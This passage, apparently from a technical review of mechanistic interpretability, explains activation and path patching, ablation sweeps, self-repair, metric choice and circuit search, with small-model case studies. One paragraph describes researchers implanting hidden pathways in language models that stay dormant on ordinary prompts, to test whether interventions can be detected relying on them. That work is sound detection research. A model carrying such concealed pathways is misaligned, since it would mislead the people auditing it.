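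They used a window of nine layers in that model because a read that fails in one layer can succeed in the next. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), which examines a small model trained on a symbolic reasoning task, also blocks several layers at once to stop information from leaking between positions.

### Swapping in a value from another run

Patching keeps the route open and changes only what differs between two prompts. For addition, the clean prompt might be "3 5 =", with the answer 8, and the corrupted prompt "7 5 =", with the answer 12. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

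1. Run the clean prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one internal value with the saved clean one.

In the third run, the input tokens, the weights and everything computed before the patch are the same as in the second. Everything that depends on the patched value is recomputed.

The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the score of the clean answer minus the score of the corrupted one. Dividing the improvement by the largest expected improvement gives

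recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the patch's recovery score is (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no net effect, and 1 means it restored the clean logit difference. A negative score means it pushed the model further towards the corrupted answer, and a score above 1 means it overshot the clean logit difference.

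Researchers often begin by patching the whole residual vector at one position and depth. In "3 5 =", the corrupted prompt differs only at the first position, so restoring that position's vector before the first layer recovers everything. Restoring the vector at "=" after the last layer does the same. In between, the score falls at the first position and rises at "=" as the information moves. If the information goes through a relay, the score also rises at the relay position for a few layers. But the patched vector contains everything that has reached that position, so a high score doesn't show which earlier heads supplied the information.

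### Enough, or needed

Researchers can also do the reverse and insert a corrupted value into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. If restoring one clean value in an otherwise corrupted run brings back the right answer, that value was sufficient, given what the two prompts have in common. If the right answer disappears when one corrupted value is inserted into an otherwise clean run, the clean value was necessary.

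A failed test in either direction is harder to interpret, as two heads A and B show.

| How the model combines A and B | Restore clean A only | Insert corrupted A only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It needs both | Answer stays wrong | Answer becomes wrong |
| Either is enough | Answer becomes right | Answer stays right |

Testing heads one at a time can miss both heads in a pair. This happens with restoration when the model needs both heads, and with inserting corrupted values when each head can compensate for the other.

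Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. When the prompt is replaced with random words, restoring the head's output alone fails because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output succeeds because it already combines both words. In the opposite test, inserting a corrupted value at the head, the neuron or either word breaks the answer. Restoring therefore finds one point through which all the needed information passes, while inserting finds the whole circuit.

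### Changing what one reader receives

Patching the residual vector at a position changes what every later head reads from that position. *Represented Is Not Computed* uses a narrower patch. It runs an original prompt and a donor prompt, then runs the original again. In that last run, when the output positions attend to one chosen source position, they receive keys and values computed from the donor's vector. Their queries still come from the original run, and all other positions still read the source's original vector.

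If the answer changes to the donor's, then the answer depends on what the output positions read directly from that source. Donors that differ in a single input show which input that information is about. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, for example, one route transferred only one of the task's three inputs. The patch replaces keys and values together, so it can change both where the heads attend and what they copy. Patching them separately would distinguish the two effects.

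Path patching applies the same idea to connections between components. Suppose that removing head A lowers the right answer's score. A may act only through a later head B, or it may act directly on the model's output while B strengthens or weakens the effect. To find out, researchers give B a changed version of A's output while everything else that reads A gets the original. They then do the same for A's direct connection to the model's output. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to trace GPT-2 Small's answer back to the heads that copied the name, and then to the heads that controlled where the copying heads attended.

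Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. For two layers f₀ and f₁ with a residual stream, they write the output as

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In a normal run, all four x's are the same input. To test the claim that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output, a researcher changes only x₃. If the claim is right, the output stays the same. In general, a researcher lists the paths hypothesized to matter and feeds a different input to all the others.

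Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. Their score is 100 percent if the listed paths reproduce the model's loss on every token and 0 if they do no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. In the standard account, a previous-token head supplies the keys, while the queries and values come straight from the tokens. This account scored 28 percent. Adding paths through first-layer heads that read their own position raised the score to 49 percent, and allowing the match to use the last three tokens raised it to 55. One head also copied tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Including the paths for this brought the score to 73.5 percent, which suggests that the heads do use the simple mechanism but also do other things.

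### Finding the layer where information arrives

A cumulative sweep can show at which layers the final position takes information from a given source. The researcher masks the final position's attention to that source in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on until it is masked in every layer. A second sweep starts at the last layer and adds earlier layers one at a time.

In this invented example, a four-layer model chooses among ten answers and needs information about b at its final position. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three ways the model might use the route.

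| Layers masked | Uses layer 2 only | Layer 2 or layer 3 is enough | Needs both layers 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Upward:** 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1–2 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1–3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1–4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Downward:** 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3–4 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 2–4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1–4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the middle column, the upward sweep falls only when it reaches layer 3, and the downward sweep only when it reaches layer 2. Either layers 1 and 2 or layers 3 and 4 are therefore enough on their own. Because the model can read through either pair, masking any single layer would change nothing, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the route is unused.

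Both curves are needed because the downward curve is the same for the first two models and the upward curve is the same for the first and third. If the upward curve falls at a later layer than the downward one, the reads are redundant. If it falls at an earlier layer, no single layer is enough. If both fall at the same layer, the read probably happens there, and masking it at every other layer will show whether that layer is enough alone.

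The curves can still miss a layer in the middle. Both would look the same whether layers 1, 2 and 3 were each enough on their own or only layers 1 and 3 were. Masking the read in every layer except layer 2 would distinguish these cases. If accuracy stays well above chance after the read is masked in every layer, information about b is probably reaching the final position through a relay.

Averages over prompts can also mislead. If half the prompts depend on layer 2 and half on layer 3, the average falls in two steps, as if both layers contributed to every answer. In a related test on a GPT-style model, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) suppressed the information that attention brought in from the context, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through all later ones (*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*). Predictions generally changed less when the suppression started at a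 later layer, but the pattern varied between tokens in the same prompt.

### Backups and compensation

Redundancy between heads can be harder to find than redundancy between layers because the backup may be idle in a normal run. When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copied the correct name in GPT-2 Small, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads, some of which had behaved quite differently before, now copied the name. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between attention layers in a language model trained without dropout. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so the removed part would still have shown an effect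 but would have looked much less important than it was.

Some of the compensation occurs because many transformers rescale the residual vector to a standard length before reading it. Suppose that one head contributes 3 to the first entry, the rest of the model contributes 4 to the second, and the read-out adds the two entries after rescaling the vector to length 1. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the result is 7/5 = 1.4, of which the head supplied 0.6. Without the head, the vector is (0, 4), so the result is 1.0. It has dropped by 0.4 instead of 0.6, though no other component has changed what it writes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

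*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another explanation for much of what looks like repair. Suppose one head adds 4 to the right answer's score and a later head always subtracts half of what the first one wrote. Together they add 2. Removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. The second head was already cancelling half of the first head's contribution in the normal run, so the smaller drop only looks like compensation.

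The main remedy is to cut suspected backups together, or to repeat the search for important heads after removing the first group. Restoring clean values can also reveal a backup that inserting corrupted values would miss. To distinguish compensation from a weak effect, researchers can measure the damage twice, once with the later heads frozen at their original outputs and once with those outputs allowed to change.

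### The measure and the pair of prompts

The recovery score of 0.75 depends on using logit differences. If the model can give only two answers, the same runs can be scored by the probability of the clean answer or by whether that answer is the more probable of the two.

| Patched logit difference | Recovered logit difference | Recovered probability | Recovered accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
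| 2.5 | 75% | 93% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 30% | 0% |

When patches are scored by accuracy, only the patch that moves the model over the threshold gets credit. Probability exaggerates changes near the threshold and hides changes when the model is already confident. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer logit differences for exploring a model, because each component adds to the logits almost independently. Zhang and Nanda add that heads that work against the right answer can go undetected when probability is the metric.

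Logit differences can also make a patch look more successful than it is. If a patch breaks the model and makes all answers equally likely, the difference becomes 0, and the score is (0 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33. The patch seems to have recovered a third of the behaviour when it has only destroyed the model's preference for the wrong answer. Looking at the two answers' logits separately and trying more than one measure can reveal this.

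The choice of prompts matters at least as much, because patching finds only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a pair of prompts about the countries led by Angela Merkel and Joe Biden. Patching between these prompts finds components that depend on which politician is named, but not components that recognise a question about countries. Changing 3 to 7 in "3 5 =" traces the first number but not the second. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change the right answer, so there is no difference for the recovery score to measure.

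Using several kinds of corruption gives a fuller picture. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses one set of prompts that changes the correct option's symbol and another that changes its content. Results may not hold when the prompts are worded differently. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit found on name prompts with filler text scored 0.33 for faithfulness on plain two-name prompts and −0.18 on prompts with three names.

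### States the model never reaches by itself

Replacing a value with one from another real prompt is less disruptive than replacing it with zero, but the result is still a mixture that no single prompt produces. One position may hold a vector from "3 5 =" while the rest come from "7 5 =". *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions often produce internal states unlike those of ordinary runs. The difference may be harmless if it has no effect on later layers. But it may also activate a mechanism that the model never uses on real inputs, which could happen to give the expected answer.

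Noise makes the problem worse. Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual prompts in two ways, by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors and by replacing the subject with a similar one. In one GPT-2 model, the peak effect of restoring the middle layers' MLPs was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms and recommend replacing tokens.

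In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect a patch that works for the wrong reason. They added hidden pathways to four language models and designed them to stay inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. They could then switch these pathways off to tell exactly which successful patches had relied on them. The distance between a patched vector and the nearest ordinary one was little help in detecting these patches, and on one task it did worse than guessing.

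Their better test reruns the patched model while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and checks how much of the decision remains. This usually exposed the hidden pathway when the pathway had pushed individual neurons out of range, but was less reliable when only the combination of their values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent on one grammar task, for one method that trains its intervention to succeed. Ordinary patches may therefore be safer than optimised ones, though the test can't rule out unusual combinations.

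### Searching for a set of routes

Testing every possible set of routes is impractical, so researchers search greedily, making the best choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones. The program in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) starts with the whole network and works backwards from its output. For each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt. If this increases the difference between the output and the original model's output by less than a chosen threshold, the connection stays corrupted for the rest of the search.

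They tried it on GPT-2 Small with sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. The program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable on some other tasks. The results were sensitive to the measure, the threshold and the choice of corrupted values, and the program tended to miss heads that work against the right answer.

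*Represented Is Not Computed* applies the greedy approach to routes between positions. It starts at the output positions and masks each possible source in the first layer, then in the first two layers, and so on. It keeps a source if the first drop in accuracy is more than 2 percentage points. It adds deeper layers to the mask while they cause further drops of more than a fifth of the first, and ends the scan after two failures in a row. Each kept source becomes a new destination, and the search continues backwards from there. Finally, it masks all the other routes together and tests the reduced model on new prompts.

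That last test is important because the search masks one source at a time. If two sources are interchangeable, masking either one alone causes no drop, so the search discards both. The reduced model then fails, which shows that something is missing. The program of Conmy and colleagues instead removes the first source and keeps the second, because removing both would cause a drop. In the opposite order, it would keep the first. Either resulting circuit works, but neither shows that the original model had two sources available.

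If five identical heads decide an answer by majority vote, any of the ten possible sets of three is sufficient. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a test of completeness, in which they remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compare how much performance drops. If it drops much less in the full model, the circuit is missing a backup. Their own circuit reached 87 percent of GPT-2 Small's logit difference on the name task. But a targeted search found groups of heads whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the model differ by almost as much as the model's original logit difference.

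In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how much repeated searches disagree. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits looked different for common and rare tokens, but connections that seemed specific to one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

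Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search, keeping the connections that most runs select, and then testing each circuit on the other kinds of input with only those connections left open. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which in this case raised the apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations had already shown that the two rules used different components, and this time the circuits differed in what they did as well as in which connections they contained.

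## Small models in which maps, probes and interventions can be compared

Attention maps, probes and interventions can each mislead in a different way, so studies that use several of them on one model are especially useful. Four such studies appeared in 2026. In a model that extracts digits, the probes suggested a calculation that the interventions did not confirm. In a classifier of elliptic curves, attention weights and patching ranked the inputs differently. The evidence is more consistent in the other two models, which look up values or rules in their prompts.

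### A digit in another base

The models in *Represented Is Not Computed* receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D. They have to give the digit that N has at that position in base B, counting the ones digit as position 0. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For example, 500 in base 7 is 1313. If D is 2, the formula gives 500 / 49 = 10.2, which rounds down to 10, and 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

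The formula suggests an algorithm that computes B^D, divides N by it, rounds down and takes the remainder. Because researchers know the intermediate numbers, they can look for each of them inside the network.

Three ten-layer models were trained from different random seeds on N from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. The answer always has two decimal digits, such as 03 or 15, so the models have two output positions, and the second also receives the first digit of the answer as input. The test used combinations of N and B that were not in the training data, though each value of N and B had appeared there in other combinations. Average accuracy was 99.83 percent.

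The researchers then trained linear probes on the vectors at every position and layer, numbering the layers 0 to 9. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe explains. A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. For comparison, the researchers tried to predict each quantity directly from N, B and D with a linear formula.

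| Quantity | Where the probe did best | R² of the probe | R² from N, B and D alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B^D | D's digit, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | D's digit, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | D's digit, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

This looks like the staged algorithm. B^D appears first, the quotient is clearest two layers later in the same place, and the answer appears at the end of the network.

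However, the same probes also worked fairly well on untrained networks, in some cases almost as well as on the trained ones. At the position of D's digit, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score for the quotients and a perfect score. An untrained network's random layers mix information from N, B and D into a vector of 384 numbers, which a linear probe can apparently combine into a good estimate of the quotient. The perfect score for B^D is also less impressive than it looks, because each model's probe data came from only ten bases. B^D therefore took just a few dozen values, and all of them were almost certainly in the probe's training data.

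To find out what the output positions use, the researchers masked those positions' attention to D's digit in progressively more layers, starting from the first layer in one sweep and from the last in another.

| Layers masked | Correct answers (%) |
| --- | --- |
| **Upward:** 0 | 99.83 |
| 0–1 | 73.08 |
| 0–2 | 55.85 |
| 0–9 | 32.06 |
| **Downward:** 4–9 | 99.75 |
| 2–9 | 91.04 |
| 1–9 | 35.06 |

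With only the reads in layers 0 and 1 left, the models gave the right answer 91 percent of the time. With only those in layer 0 left, accuracy was 35 percent, so most of the 91 percent depended on layer 1. Accuracy was still 73 percent without the reads in layers 0 and 1, so later reads can make up for much of the loss. With every layer masked, accuracy was 32 percent, roughly what a model could get by knowing N and B and guessing D. In bases of 10 or more, the numbers have at most three digits, and the prompts ask for each digit plus one position beyond the last, so most numbers allow only three or four values of D.

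In layer 1, attention reads the vector that D's digit has after layer 0. The probes detected the quotient most clearly after layer 2, so later reads might matter more if the output positions relied on it. But the probes also detected it earlier, so timing alone can't show whether the output positions relied on the quotient.

The researchers settled the question with patches that changed only what the output positions read from D's digit. They first patched layer 1 alone, using donor prompts with the same N and B but a different D. The answer changed to the donor's in 67.63 percent of cases and stayed the same in 25.11 percent. In one of the three models, only 43 percent of answers changed to the donor's, compared with about 80 percent in the other two.

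Then they patched the route in every layer, using donors that differed from the original prompt in N alone, B alone or D alone. The output positions still got all their other information from the original prompt. The table below shows why this is a good test, using an invented example in which the original prompt has N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, and the answer is 3.

| Donor | Answer if the route carries ⌊N / B^D⌋ | Answer if it carries B^D | Answer if it carries only D |
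| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N = 300 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B = 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The results matched the last column. The models always kept their original answer when the donor differed only in N or only in B. When the donor differed in D, they never kept it, and they gave the donor's answer in 99.84 percent of cases. The test counted only answers, so it would have missed an influence too weak to change one. Still, the output positions clearly take D, not the quotient, from this position, although a probe can find the quotient there.

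A greedy search for a small set of sufficient routes found little sign that the model combined N, B and D at some other position before the output. The search kept 28.33 percent of the possible links between positions, and accuracy was 93.40 percent with all other links masked. In this reduced model, information about N, B and D travels to the output positions along separate routes. Of the 18 links found in any of the three models, 17 appeared in all of them. The researchers repeated the search with nine threshold settings per model. In three of the 27 searches, a link appeared between the label in front of N and the label in front of B, but no stable link joined the three routes before the output.

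These results do not rule out the staged calculation. Once N, B and D have arrived, the MLPs at the output positions could still compute B^D, divide and take the remainder. The researchers did not work out what happens there. The reduced model also lost about six percentage points of accuracy, so some of the discarded routes contribute to the full model's accuracy.

They suggest why a position might hold numbers that no later step reads from it. An MLP uses the same weights at every position, so weights that help form the answer at the output positions may also produce related quantities elsewhere. A five-layer model gave similar results, including the patches that changed the answer only when D changed.

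### Information that is present but unused

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already found this gap between represented and used information in BERT, a much larger model. They trained a linear probe to recover a property of each word, such as its part of speech, and removed the directions the probe used. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words.

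Removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
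| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could recover the start of a phrase from BERT fairly well, but removing that information did not harm BERT's performance. They removed it near the end of the network, so BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Removing information about grammatical relations caused a huge drop in performance, but mostly because it took away almost all of BERT's 768 dimensions. More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* similarly found that when a model judged factual statements, many of the features a probe relied on most seemed to have little influence on the model's behaviour.

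In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared removing a property with cutting the attention read that the task needs. They used two-layer, one-head models trained on nested brackets. After "( [ { } ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")", because a closing bracket must match the most recent one that is still open. The researchers probed for nesting depth and for the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The correlation between the probe's estimates and the true values was 0.67 for depth but only 0.35 for distance, so distance was at best weakly decodable.

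When a closing bracket was due, the second layer's head gave about 98 percent or more of its attention to the bracket it had to match. Masking that one attention link cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while masking a random link cut it by about one. Removing the eight directions that best encoded distance lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. Removing the directions for depth also had little effect.

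The model may still use depth and distance. When Sharma and colleagues removed the directions found by the probes from the head's queries and keys, attention to the right bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. The results may differ because the directions were removed at different points. The probes used vectors from the end of the last layer, and removing directions there can affect only the final read-out, because attention has already taken place. The same directions could therefore have helped the head find the right bracket and been useless afterwards. The evidence for this is incomplete, since the researchers do not report how much removing random directions from the queries and keys would have reduced that attention.

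Replacing the state that holds an intermediate result can also show that a model uses that result. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow a path around a cycle of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the connections in shuffled order, then gives a start node and a number of hops. One of the models passes its vectors through the same block of four layers eight times.

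At the position just before the answer, probes found the nodes along the path one after another, a few layers apart. But in an ordinary 32-layer model that had also learned the task, probes on a four-hop path found no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers, then found all three intermediate nodes and the answer between layers 26 and 30.

Sesodia and colleagues tested whether the looped model used the intermediate nodes by stopping it partway, replacing its vectors at the answer positions with those from another prompt, and letting the remaining loops finish. The other prompt had the same cycle but a different start node. If the answer changed to match the other prompt, the vectors could also have still held the start node, so they repeated the test with prompts that had the same start node but a different cycle. They conclude from the patching that the model relies on the sequence of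 nodes to reach its answer.

The looped model holds its intermediate nodes at the position that gives the answer, where every later layer builds on them. In the digit task, by contrast, the quotient was at D's digit, so it could have affected the answer only if some later position had read it from there.

### Attention and effect in elliptic curves

In a model that classifies elliptic curves, attention and patching give conflicting results. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many solutions in fractions, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. For each prime p, the difference between the expected and actual number of solutions modulo p, called the Frobenius trace a_p, gives a clue to the rank.

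Researchers trained a two-layer encoder, a transformer without a causal mask, to distinguish rank 0 from rank 1. The input is a sequence of 128 numbers, with the traces at the prime positions. A classification token collects information from the sequence, and the model computes its answer from that token. The model's accuracy was above 99 percent on both classes.

The weights of the most important neurons explain much of this success. An older method for estimating the rank, the Mestre-Nagao sum, adds up the traces at primes p with weights proportional to log(p) / p. The input weights of the neuron that best separated the two classes ordered the primes almost exactly as this formula does, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The model had learned part of a known method from the traces alone. A linear probe using just 20 of the 512 neurons in that layer could distinguish the two ranks almost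 perfectly.

The attention maps partly support this. In all 50 models the researchers trained, the classification token gave between 2 and 50 times as much attention to prime positions as to the others. Among the primes, however, attention was a poor guide to which inputs had the largest effects. When the researchers patched the inputs one prime at a time, the prime 31 had the largest effect, although its attention weight was below 0.01. The prime 11 received much more attention but was not among the ten with the largest effects.

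The researchers conclude that attention weights are separate from the flow of information that affects the answer, but their comparison supports only a narrower claim because the attention figure comes from a single head. Information about 31 must have reached the classification token through attention, since there is no other route. Another head may have read it directly, or a relay position may have collected it in the first layer. The same head could also have copied a long vector from 31 despite the small weight. To test the general claim, researchers would need to add up what all the heads copied in both layers, or mask the reads from 31 one route at a time.

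The formula doesn't explain the ranking either. Traces tend to grow in proportion to √p, so a typical change at p should alter the Mestre-Nagao sum in proportion to log(p) / √p. That ratio is 0.72 for p = 11 and 0.62 for p = 31, so 11 should matter slightly more. The patching result therefore probably depends on more than the one sum that the best neurons compute.

Looking only at the size of the read-out weights would also have been misleading, because the five neurons with the largest weights were nearly useless for telling the two classes apart, even when combined.

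### Fetching the value of a variable

The model that Exoo and colleagues trained to add modulo 59 can also take letters in place of numbers. The prompt first assigns values to the letters and then gives the sum, with the plus sign in front. In "b 17 a 42 + b 19 =", the model has to look up b and add 19 to get 36. The real prompts also contain padding at random places, so that the model can't rely on assignments having fixed positions.

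The model has two layers with one head each, and its attention maps show where each position reads.

| Layer | Reading position | What it reads | What it receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 | the b before it | the label b |
| 1 | 42 | the a before it | the label a |
| 1 | = | the operands b and 19 | the label b and the number 19 |
| 2 | = | 17 and 19 | the two numbers to add |

This is a modified induction head, in which the second layer's query and key both depend on what the first layer wrote. In the first layer, the "=" position receives the letter b from the sum, and the position of 17 receives b from the assignment. The second layer then matches the two. If both operands are letters, the "=" position receives both and attends to the values assigned to them.

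The weights support this reading of the maps. Exoo and colleagues took the label that the first layer would write for each letter and calculated how strongly the second layer would match it with the label for each letter in the set. The score was highest when the two letters were the same. They also used the weights to explain how the first layer links a number to its letter. Numbers attend strongly to letters in general, and the attention score also tends to rise for more recent positions. In the part of the prompt that assigns values, these two effects are enough to pick out the letter immediately before the number. The head therefore uses both position and content, although its map looks like that of a previous-token head.

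The second half of the calculation has stronger support. The vector that reaches the last MLP is nearly the same whether the prompt gave the numbers directly or through letters. The researchers also added up what the head would copy from two numbers and fed the sum into the MLP without running any attention. This gave the right answer for 99.94 percent of all pairs, so the MLP and the read-out can do the addition on their own once attention has delivered the numbers.

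Changes during training also link the attention route to the answers. The researchers had kept certain letters out of one of the two places in the training sums to test whether the model would generalise. Until about step 14,500, it failed when b was the second operand. During that time, "=" attended less to b than to the other letters in the first layer, and did not attend properly to b's value in the second. Over the next 1,500 steps, attention and accuracy improved together. The final model correctly answered 99.6 percent of sums with letters in places where it had not seen them in training. But training changes many weights at once, so this is weaker evidence than cutting the route in a finished model.

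Exoo and colleagues do not report masking or patching these reads in the full model. This gap matters less than it would in a larger model, because the value of b has few ways to reach "=". With one head per layer, "=" can read 17 directly in either layer, or use the second layer to read a later position that collected 17 in the first. The map shows the first layer attending to the operands and the second attending to the values. A small attention weight elsewhere could still carry information, and masking the second-layer read from 17 would be an easy way to check.

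A second training run showed similar jumps in accuracy at different times, but its trouble was with the letter k as the first operand.

### Applying a rule by position

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, tested a similar kind of lookup with more interventions. Their model has to apply a rule that it sees only in the prompt. In this example, letters stand for colours and S is a function that rearranges its two arguments:

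| Part of the prompt | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Question | A S B |
| Colour assignments | A=red, B=blue, D=pink |
| Definition of S | B S D = pink blue pink |

The last part shows what S does. In "B S D", B is in place 1 and D is in place 3, so the output "pink blue pink" follows the order 3, 1, 3. Applying the same order to the opening question, "A S B", gives "blue red blue".

The model has two parts with two layers each. The encoder reads the prompt without a causal mask, and the decoder writes the answer one colour at a time while attending to the encoder's vectors. Tang and colleagues found that the attention heads carry out three steps:

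1. In the definition of S, each colour collects the place of the letter it stands for, so "pink blue pink" gets the labels 3, 1, 3.
2. The colours in the assignments collect the places of their letters in the question, so red gets the label 1 and blue gets the label 3.
3. The decoder reads the first colour in the definition and picks up its label, 3. It then finds the assigned colour with the same label and writes "blue". It repeats this for the next two colours.

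The second step relays information across two encoder layers. In the first layer, the B in "B=blue" attends to the B in the question and copies its position. In the second layer, "blue" attends to the B beside it and copies that information. In the third step, the definition supplies the query, the question supplies the key, and the value is the colour itself.

The model uses two heads to find the places in the first step. One copies the letter's position to the colour, and the other copies S's position. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model then compares the two positions to get the letter's place within the definition. When they removed either head, the decoder's vectors no longer grouped neatly by place, but the grouping remained when they kept these two heads and removed all the others in the encoder.

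The researchers began with the head that contributed most to the final scores. For the first three colours of an answer, its highest attention weight fell on the correct next colour more than 90 percent of the time. They then used path patching to work backwards to the heads that supplied its queries and keys. They could find the important heads for the keys by keeping only one encoder head at a time. No single head was enough for the queries, so they removed heads one at a time instead.

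If the model matches labels for places, swapping the labels should change which colour it picks. Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of A and B at the head that copies it from the question, while keeping the output head's queries fixed. As they had predicted, the output head's attention moved from the correct colour to the other one. Randomly shuffling the positions did not have this systematic effect.

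The model's answers changed less than its attention. Accuracy fell from 94 to 76 percent, probably because two other decoder heads do a similar job and the swap did not fully control them. Removing any single head had little effect on accuracy. The maps, the path patching and the swap are all evidence for the same circuit, but the model doesn't depend on that circuit alone.

Tang and colleagues also trained linear probes at every position to identify which function the prompt defined. None did better than chance, and they conclude that the model reroutes tokens without storing a representation of the function. Linear probes can miss a nonlinear representation, but the circuit offers a good reason for their failure. The order 3, 1, 3 is spread over three colours in the prompt, and the decoder looks up one label at a time, so no single vector has to describe the whole function.

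Tang and colleagues found nearly the same circuit in a second model with three layers in each part and fewer heads per layer, except that one head performed the functions of two. The method only works for prompts with the familiar layout. When they moved the function symbol to the front, changing "A S B" to "S A B", the original model's accuracy fell to chance.

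## Why swapping two inputs can leave the answer unchanged

A model that adds correctly gives the same answer to "3 5 =" and "5 3 =". Its output has swap symmetry, meaning it stays the same when two inputs trade places. The architecture may make the two orders indistinguishable, in which case the symmetry holds for any weights, even random ones. Or the model may be able to tell the orders apart but have learned in training to treat the two inputs alike. It may also handle each order separately and get both right, as a table of memorised answers would.

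Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations. If an untrained model already gives identical scores for both orders, the architecture is responsible. If the same architecture can learn subtraction, where order matters, the architecture can't be the whole explanation. Telling a learned symmetry from two separate correct answers is harder, and researchers have to look at sums the model gets wrong or at its internal vectors.

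### A sum that ignores order

Suppose a one-layer model has no positional encoding and gives its answer at "=". Each token then has the same vector wherever it appears. The query always comes from "=", so a token's attention score depends only on which token it is. Write s(t) for the score of token t and v(t) for the vector that the head copies from it. If we ignore the attention that "=" gives to itself, the head writes

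output = (exp(s(a)) · v(a) + exp(s(b)) · v(b)) / (exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b)))

Swapping a and b only reorders the terms in each sum, so the head's output is the same. Everything after the head therefore receives the same vector, so all the model's scores are identical for the two orders.

Swapping two inputs can leave the answer unchanged even when their weights differ. Suppose token 3 has a score of ln 3 and token 5 has a score of 0. The exponentials are 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, whichever token comes first. If a position signal then raises the first token's score by ln 3, that token's exponential triples. In the last column of this table, the head copies the plain numbers.

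| Prompt | Position signal | Weight on token 3 | Weight on token 5 | Head writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 5 = | none | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 5 3 = | none | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
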